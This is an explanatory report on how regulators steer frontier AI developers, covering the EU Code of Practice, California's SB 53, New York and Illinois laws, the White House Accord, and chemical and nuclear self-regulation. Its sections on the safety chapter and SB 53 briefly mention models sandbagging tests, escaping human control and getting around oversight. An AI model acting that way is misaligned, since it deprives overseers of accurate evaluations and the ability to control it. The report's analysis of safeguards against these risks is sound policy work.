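# How regulators steer frontier AI developers that keep operational control of their systems

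## What regulators can reach when the developer runs the system

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each passed a law aimed partly or wholly at the severe risks of these models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. These laws leave developers in charge of their models but require them to take steps such as writing a safety plan, reporting accidents or letting an auditor in, and penalise those that fail to. This influence is indirect, and people disagree about how much it changes what happens inside the companies.

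### Operational control

Operational control is the day-to-day power to decide when a training run starts, which tests a model must pass before release, who gets access, what the monitoring looks for and when to shut the model down. When the developer holds this power, a regulator who wants to change any of these decisions has to get the developer's staff to carry out the change, even if it is drastic. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, but the developer would build and maintain the switch, according to the National Law Review's summary of the new Illinois law (2026).

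One of the milder tools is a voluntary request. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies may decline. The White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders could not check what the tests covered (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

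If the state owned or ran the laboratory, an official could order a training run halted and read the logs without a formal demand. The official would still depend on the engineers to explain the logs, but they would all be in one chain of command. The state would also have to police itself, which governments do not always do well. Oversight, however close, leaves the company in charge of operations. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes American meat plants, where the law requires government inspectors to be on site continuously while the company runs the line.

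### What the firm knows and the state does not

Those meat inspectors also show that regulators can be on site and still not know what is happening there. They checked carcasses by sight and smell, and microbial contamination is hard to detect that way. A regulator of frontier AI starts from a worse position because it has only public information and whatever the developer hands over. The developer has the training data, the full test results, the record of odd behaviour during internal use and a fair idea of what each safeguard would cost. Economists call this gap information asymmetry.

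Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a socially good result more easily than the government can. But the firm gains too little from that result to pay for it in full, and it has no reason to reveal what it knows. Private and public interests do overlap. A food company that makes its customers ill will not last, and an AI developer presumably does not want its model in the news for a cyberattack. Regulators are needed because this overlap is only partial.

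Part of what regulators lack is expert staff. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (Toner and Fist, 2023), which drew on workshops with academics, companies and civil society, listed the lack of AI capacity inside regulatory agencies among the obstacles to detailed requirements. Three years later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, said that much of the relevant expertise was still in the companies.

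AI develops faster than regulation, which makes this worse. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems. Newer models have since far surpassed all three, while the EU's AI Act, which became law that same year, is still being phased in. Singer and colleagues call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed. They read California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Under the law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get some power to check the companies' claims.

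A reporting duty can only give the state what the developer already knows, and some of what regulators need to know is unknown to developers too. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, by developers as well as officials, and that many safety practices are still immature. If nobody knows whether a safeguard holds up against a determined attacker, someone has to test it.

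### Where a rule can take hold

Coglianese and Lazer divide what a firm does into planning, acting and output, and sort regulation by the stage it reaches. A rule that prescribes means reaches the acting stage, because it names the equipment or procedure the firm must use. A rule that requires results reaches the output, for example with a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method open. A rule that requires planning makes the firm study its own hazards and write procedures for them. They call this last approach management-based regulation. (Their usual name for required results is performance-based regulation, and for prescribed means, technology-based regulation.)

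In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, required results suit an industry when the government can cheaply and accurately measure the output or something that tracks it well. Prescribed means work when firms are similar and their technology changes little, because one good method then suits them all for years. If the government can neither measure the output nor name a good method, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for required planning.

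Frontier AI seems to be a case where regulators can neither easily prescribe means nor easily measure results. The few companies at the frontier train their models in broadly similar ways, so the main obstacle to prescribing means is probably that methods change over time, rather than that firms differ. The most important result is the absence of a catastrophe, which inspectors cannot measure directly. Test scores stand in for it, but experts dispute how well they track real danger. These difficulties are a reason to try required planning, but they are not evidence that it works. Coglianese and Lazer call its benefits potential, because the regulator still has to get the firm to take public goals seriously in its plan and then to carry the plan out.

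The regulatory tools now in use or under discussion for frontier AI fall on this scheme as follows:

- A code of practice can address any stage. The EU's code for general-purpose AI works largely through planning, since it asks providers of the most capable models for a written safety framework.
- A legal duty to write a safety plan reaches the planning stage. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish one.
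- A performance target reaches the output. An example would be a cap on how often a model gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen in a fixed test. None of the four laws sets such a figure.
- Reporting duties are harder to place. Coglianese and Lazer would go by the purpose: a duty that exists to make managers notice their own risks is an elementary form of required planning, while for a duty that exists to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal. The Illinois duty to report critical safety incidents plausibly serves both purposes.
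- Inspections and information requests let officials check what happened at any stage. The European Commission's AI Office, for instance, can demand a provider's documents.
- An independent audit hands that checking to an outside firm. Illinois will require one every year, to test whether a developer complies with its own safety framework.
- Penalties have no stage of their own and attach to whatever duty the firm breaks. In Illinois, a developer that materially misrepresents its catastrophic risks will face one.

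Few items in this list prescribe a specific method, though the laws do contain some that do. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns, but that rule governs how the company treats its staff. An equivalent rule for the model itself would require developers to use a particular training method, and it could be obsolete within a year or two.

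### Principles or specific rules

The drafters of a requirement must also decide how specific to make it. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that names the protocol for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. The rule is easier and cheaper to enforce and gives the developer more certainty about what is required, but it becomes outdated quickly and encourages box-ticking. The principle is more adaptable and suits a regulator who does not yet know what conduct would serve the goal.

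Lawmakers can leave some requirements to the developer and fix others in the same statute. The Illinois act has each developer write its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but requires it to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. Requirements would probably grow more specific over time. The authors say their advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives nevertheless diverge from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They add that anyone who rejects these assumptions might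 prefer more rules.

The last of these is in tension with the recommendation, because principles take more skill to enforce than rules do, and the proposal assumes that regulators are short of skill. The chapter responds by also assuming that regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules in advance. That is plausible, but judging adequacy still takes evidence and people who can assess it, and an inexperienced official with a vague standard may well accept the developer's interpretation of that standard. Much of the case for principles therefore depends on regulators gaining the extra capacity.

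Toner and Fist proposed a more cautious approach that begins with a registry in which developers tell the government about training compute, test results and risk management for their largest models. Developers would report whichever safety assessments they already run, and the government would make these assessments mandatory once the methods had matured.

### The four regimes

The AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and gives their providers extra safety and security duties. The state laws use the term "frontier developers" and reserve their heaviest duties for large ones. All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a first test of who is covered.

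| Regime | Who is covered | Responsible authority | Main duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General enforces; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
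| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General enforces; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General enforces; the state's emergency management agency also receives reports | 1 January 2028; disclosure statements and the ban on false statements from 1 January 2027 |

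Toner and Fist note that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, that it correlates strongly with what a model can do, and that a high threshold spares small companies. But they doubted that a compute test would suffice for long, because new methods may need less compute and strict duties above a threshold encourage developers to count their compute in ways that keep them below it. They compare this to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. Under the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a frontier model and still avoid the heaviest state duties.

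The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December 2026, and states were still legislating in its absence (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The federal government's safety arrangements with developers were voluntary. They included a September accord with six companies that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026). In the United Kingdom, a government institute tests models by agreement with their developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that the government elected in 2024 had yet to deliver the law on frontier development it had promised.

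### From a duty to safer practice

Any of these laws can make a model safer only through a sequence of steps, each of which can fail. The law must impose a duty, the developer must respond to it, and the regulator must learn something new from the response. Someone must then correct what is wrong, and the correction must leave the developer's practice safer than it would otherwise have been.

Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to describe the developer's response. Let C be the cost of planning, and M the firm's net payoff from carrying out its plan, which may be negative and which the firm learns only by planning. Let P1 be the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 the expected penalty for planning and then not following through. Once it has a plan, the firm carries it out if M > −P2, meaning that any net loss from doing so is smaller than the penalty. It plans in the first place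 if the payoff it expects, minus C, is greater than −P1.

If planning pays for itself (M is positive), the regulator only needs to require a plan, because the firm will carry it out for its own benefit. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If planning does not pay for itself (M is negative), the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case, and a safeguard that delays the release of a profitable AI model seems to be an example. They also warn that a firm that expects the government to hold it to its plans has a reason to plan less, or to hide options that would help the public but cost the firm money. An AI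 developer could protect itself in the same way by writing a plan too vague to violate.

How much a regulator knows depends on whether it can check more than the firm's paperwork. American food inspectors may review a plant's safety plan and all its records, and they may also take their own samples. The nearest equivalent for AI is for officials to test the model themselves, but the developer controls the access they need. Correcting a failure then requires someone with both the knowledge and the authority to insist on it. The food rules leave much of this to the company, which must find the cause of a failure, remove it and keep the affected products off the market.

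Showing that a law made practice safer is the hardest step. The Massachusetts figure comes from facilities' reports on their own projects. It does not show how far toxic chemical use fell, or what the facilities would have done without the law. The same problem arises when crediting an AI law with a change. In 2024, before the duties in any of the four laws applied, Schuett and colleagues observed that frontier developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities. The fact that a company runs such tests today therefore does not by itself show that a law caused it to do so.

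## Codes of practice

When a firm has to plan for its own risks, a code of practice is one way to tell it what kind of plan the regulator would accept. The code sets out fairly detailed measures that a firm may adopt to show that it meets a broader legal duty. Adopting the code is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't adopt it must still meet the duty.

The main code for frontier AI is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

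### Where the legal weight comes from

The binding duties are in the AI Act. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to a guide to the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 states these duties broadly and does not specify how much testing is enough. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and help with writing codes that fill in the detail.

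Under Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with their duties until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

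A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies. Article 55(2) gives this presumption only to standards, although CSET describes the Code as having the same effect. The opening objectives of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

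The Code matters in practice mostly because the Commission treats firms that sign it differently from firms that do not. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A firm that does not sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

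The gap analysis gives the Code some influence even over developers that reject it. A developer can skip a measure it thinks is misguided, but it may have to tell the Commission what it does instead and why that is good enough.

Signing the code is a limited commitment. A senior executive signs a form, and the firm can withdraw at any time. The Commission also said that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not carry out everything immediately after signing. A firm that withdraws must still comply with Article 55 but loses the easier route to doing so.

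### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. Nine of the experts led the safety chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. (Two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, also co-wrote some of the research on frontier regulation in the previous section, so the Code and that research are not entirely independent of each other.)

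The experts revised the text over several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other specialists. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The final version of the chapter has ten. The chairs left key performance indicators out of the third draft and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead, choosing what the previous section called required planning over required results.

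The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out ten weeks late (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), leaving providers about three weeks before the Act's duties began to apply. Delay could have helped the companies only up to a point, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August.

### What the safety chapter requires

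A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework. It describes when the firm will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk and who is responsible. The firm also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The firm must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year after release, the firm checks whether the framework is still adequate and records any failure to follow it.

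The next step is to identify risks. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the full text, lists four that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. These risks count as systemic only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

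For each risk, the signatory then works out how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". The testing requirements are stricter. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic misuser could, and they must guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

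After the analysis, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict the model or take it off the market. This is probably the strongest commitment in the chapter, but the developer both writes and applies the acceptance criteria, and the AI Office does not approve models before release.

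The chapter is much more specific about security measures than about safety measures. Safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives examples, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or giving access only to vetted users, and the firm chooses among them. Security measures protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. The required measures include a register of every stored copy of an unreleased model's parameters and, as appropriate, encryption with at least 256-bit security. Defences must take into account an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Firms may substitute other security measures that achieve the same objective. The difference makes sense because cybersecurity is an older field with methods that most specialists accept.

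A signatory should give the AI Office a Model Report by the time its model goes on the market. In it, the signatory explains why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the signatory's plans for the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends the main justification on time.

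The samples let officials see what produced the scores. Five are enough for them to notice that a test is badly designed or that the model misunderstood the task. Five would rarely reveal behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, but the AI Office can ask for more.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could apply often if qualified evaluators are scarce.

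After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the first exception. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days.

Developers must update the Model Report when the facts change, which can include a serious incident, a new capability or a better test. They must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Separate deadlines apply to reporting serious incidents.

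The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still called the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had not published a safety framework and many model descriptions left out safety tests.

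Much of the chapter depends on words such as "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* concludes that the Code leaves several questions unanswered, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and so gives providers some leeway. How much leeway they have will depend on what the AI Office accepts.

### Signatories and refusals

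About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. No Chinese companies were on the list, according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews, the company complained that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI". The Act still applies to Meta, but Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories do.

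Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which has the heaviest testing duties, and declined the chapters that apply to all providers. According to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

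The number of signatories has since fallen. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by 9 September, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Eight names had gone and one had been added, with no explanation on the page. The eight, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, are not frontier developers, so their departure hardly affects the safety chapter, whose chairs had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the chairs gave as examples of the most advanced on the EU market, were still on the list in September, and Meta was still absent.

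Although Meta has objected to another European code, at the start of August 2026 it accepted one on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

Just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company's own account is weak evidence that it complies, but the timing suggests that the Code had become the natural format for such an account.

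The Code's text has not changed, but its interpretation has developed in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes a report on the group's July meeting that the AI Office published on 3 August 2026. The AI Office said that analysing how people use a model can be part of monitoring after release and inform the risk assessment. It also said it would accept marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict conditions on evidence and procedure. In these clauses, a developer reserves the right to relax its safeguards if, for example, a rival has already released an equally dangerous model.

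### A code without a statute

In the United States, the nearest federal equivalent is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with President Trump. Formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", it is a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

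On 3 December officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives four steps and their dates:

1. By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety.
2. By the same day, it announces a process for internal controls that monitor the alignment of its models, so that they do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
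3. By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls.
4. Also by 31 January, it aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

The dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary pledges, since anyone can ask in February whether a company has hired an auditor. The content is harder to check because each company sets its own internal standards and its own board committee reviews whether it has met them. In Europe, signatories send their frameworks and test results to an authority that can act on the underlying legal duty. The Accord has no underlying legal duty, so the phrase "morally binding" in Duball's headline is a fair description of its force.

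Meta signed the Accord after refusing the EU Code. The two decisions are compatible, because the Accord asks for much less detail and has no copyright chapter. They are also what one would expect if Meta preferred commitments nobody can enforce.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Older industries offer some evidence on whether codes work when companies run them. American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to take part. Members committed to codes on matters such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning.

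King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that more than 3,000 plants reported to a federal inventory between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how harmful each chemical is. They compared each plant's releases with the norm for its size and sector, and followed members and non-members over time. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

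King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes, because the association did not require outside inspection and had no real sanctions for members that fell short. However, companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data do not capture. Toxic releases are also only one of the things the codes covered, so the result does not show whether members had fewer accidents.

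Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every utility with a reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO worked. It sent teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. The public did not see the grades, but INPO's president showed them to the industry's assembled chief executives. An executive whose plant did badly had to face peers who knew that another accident at any plant could shut them all down.

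Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble in running a reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this drop. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, and every utility joined INPO, so researchers had no non-members to compare with members.

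Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator, because peer pressure became much more effective once the regulator had shown that it would close a reactor. INPO had pressed the plant's owner to improve for years with little success. In 1987 the regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left.

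INPO differed from early Responsible Care in several ways. INPO's inspectors went into the plants, while the chemical association relied heavily on members' own reports. Poor performers faced pressure from their peers, backed by a regulator that could stop operations. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership for coverage. And the utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their reactors.

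The EU Code has some of these advantages. A public authority stands behind it, there are few developers, and outsiders can test the models. The companies also have some shared interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring harsher rules on all of them. But they compete directly for customers and staff, and a developer would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods, so peer inspections like INPO's would be hard to copy. The Accord currently looks more like Responsible Care, although its external auditors could change that if they get real access and someone acts on what they find.

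### Industry's influence on the text

An obvious objection to the EU Code is that the companies it covers helped to shape it. In a statement quoted by ICAEW, an accountancy body, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, urged the drafters to include such programmes. Booth and Woolslayer, who work there, say that many of the firm's recommendations are in the final text, and the security measures do include bug bounties. Bug bounties may well be good security practice, but including them also benefits HackerOne's business. The loss of the performance indicators is less clear evidence of industry influence, because the drafters had their own reasons to avoid fixed numbers in a field where tests change so quickly.

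Developers had run most of the relevant tests, and a code that ignored their experience could have demanded things that do not work. This is a persuasive reason to consult them, but it does not show that they had to control the drafting because nobody else knew enough to write the text, as is usually argued. In Europe, independent experts led the work, and companies commented alongside everyone else.

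Chemical companies knew their plants as well as utilities knew their reactors, and both industries wrote their own codes. But under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, nobody inspected plants or acted against members that had not done what the code required. This suggests that knowledge of the industry is not enough to make a code work, and that who checks compliance probably matters more than who drafts the code.

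The companies also keep some influence over the Code now that the drafting is over. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so the benchmark weakens if they all settle for weak safeguards. The drafters limited this by requiring "state of the art" methods in many places, a term they define as going beyond best practice. Companies also have influence over updates. The European Commission plans to review the text at least every two years, but will ask signatories to consent to changes and sign the new version. A company that dislikes a stricter code can decline to sign and go back to proving compliance on its own.

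The strength of that threat depends on how attractive the easier route is, and the route is attractive only if the AI Office scrutinises everyone else closely. The chairs of the safety chapter seem to have recognised this. In a statement published with the final text, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with faster hiring and better pay for technical experts. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

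## Safety plans that developers write and the law enforces

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sends its safety framework to the AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but a company has to follow the ones it chooses (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the state can penalise it if it departs from what it published.

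In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but objected that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 therefore made publishing a framework mandatory and allowed the Attorney General to enforce the published text.

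### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
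4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
7. protecting the parameters of unreleased models against theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
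9. governing the company so that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The phrase "how the developer approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. A developer that omitted outside assessors from its plan would break the law, but one that promised to consult them whenever it considered this useful would probably have covered the topic. The statute itself sets no capability threshold or minimum safeguard.

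The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification, but no official has to approve either one. The wording seems to let a developer loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version and publish the new text a few weeks later.

By the time a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else the developer did to follow the framework. It can be part of a system card, the safety document that developers usually publish with a model. The report gives outsiders some basis for comparing the framework's general promises with what the developer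 did for a particular model.

This comparison is useful only if the company tells the truth. SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. Both bans exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer said that a safeguard worked and honestly believed it, but had never tested the safeguard, a court might well find the statement unreasonable.

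The good-faith exception covers a developer's statements but not its failure to comply with its own framework, which the act punishes separately. As written, the act could spare a developer that honestly misread its framework from liability for saying it had complied, but still hold it liable for not complying.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public might therefore be unable to see the text most relevant to a dispute, but it would still exist for a court to examine.

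The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but faces no fine under it.

### What New York and Illinois change

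New York and Illinois follow the same basic design as California and differ mainly in who checks the developer. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Illinois does require a yearly audit, while New York relies on its oversight office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no whistleblower protections in the New York act.

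SB 53 protects whistleblowers, whose reports are needed to enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the people most likely to know that a company skipped a test. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors every quarter what has come through it.

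A court challenge to another law could threaten the duty to publish in all three states. Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is suing to overturn California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company considers the requirement compelled speech that violates the First Amendment. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court.

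The effect on SB 53 would depend on how demanding a test the judges apply. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws might survive. California wants a lenient test that would leave states freer to require disclosure. The lower court applied a test between the two, and according to Transformer even that would give companies a stronger basis for suing. If the courts struck down the publication duties, a state could still try to enforce the duty to follow a framework, but outsiders would have trouble noticing a breach.

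### One threshold from start to finish

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that applied when SB 53 took effect shows what a state might be able to enforce. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into categories and defines a High and a Critical level for each. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do this by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

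A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board oversees the process and can overturn the decision.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's list of those safeguards: safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement supported by threat intelligence.

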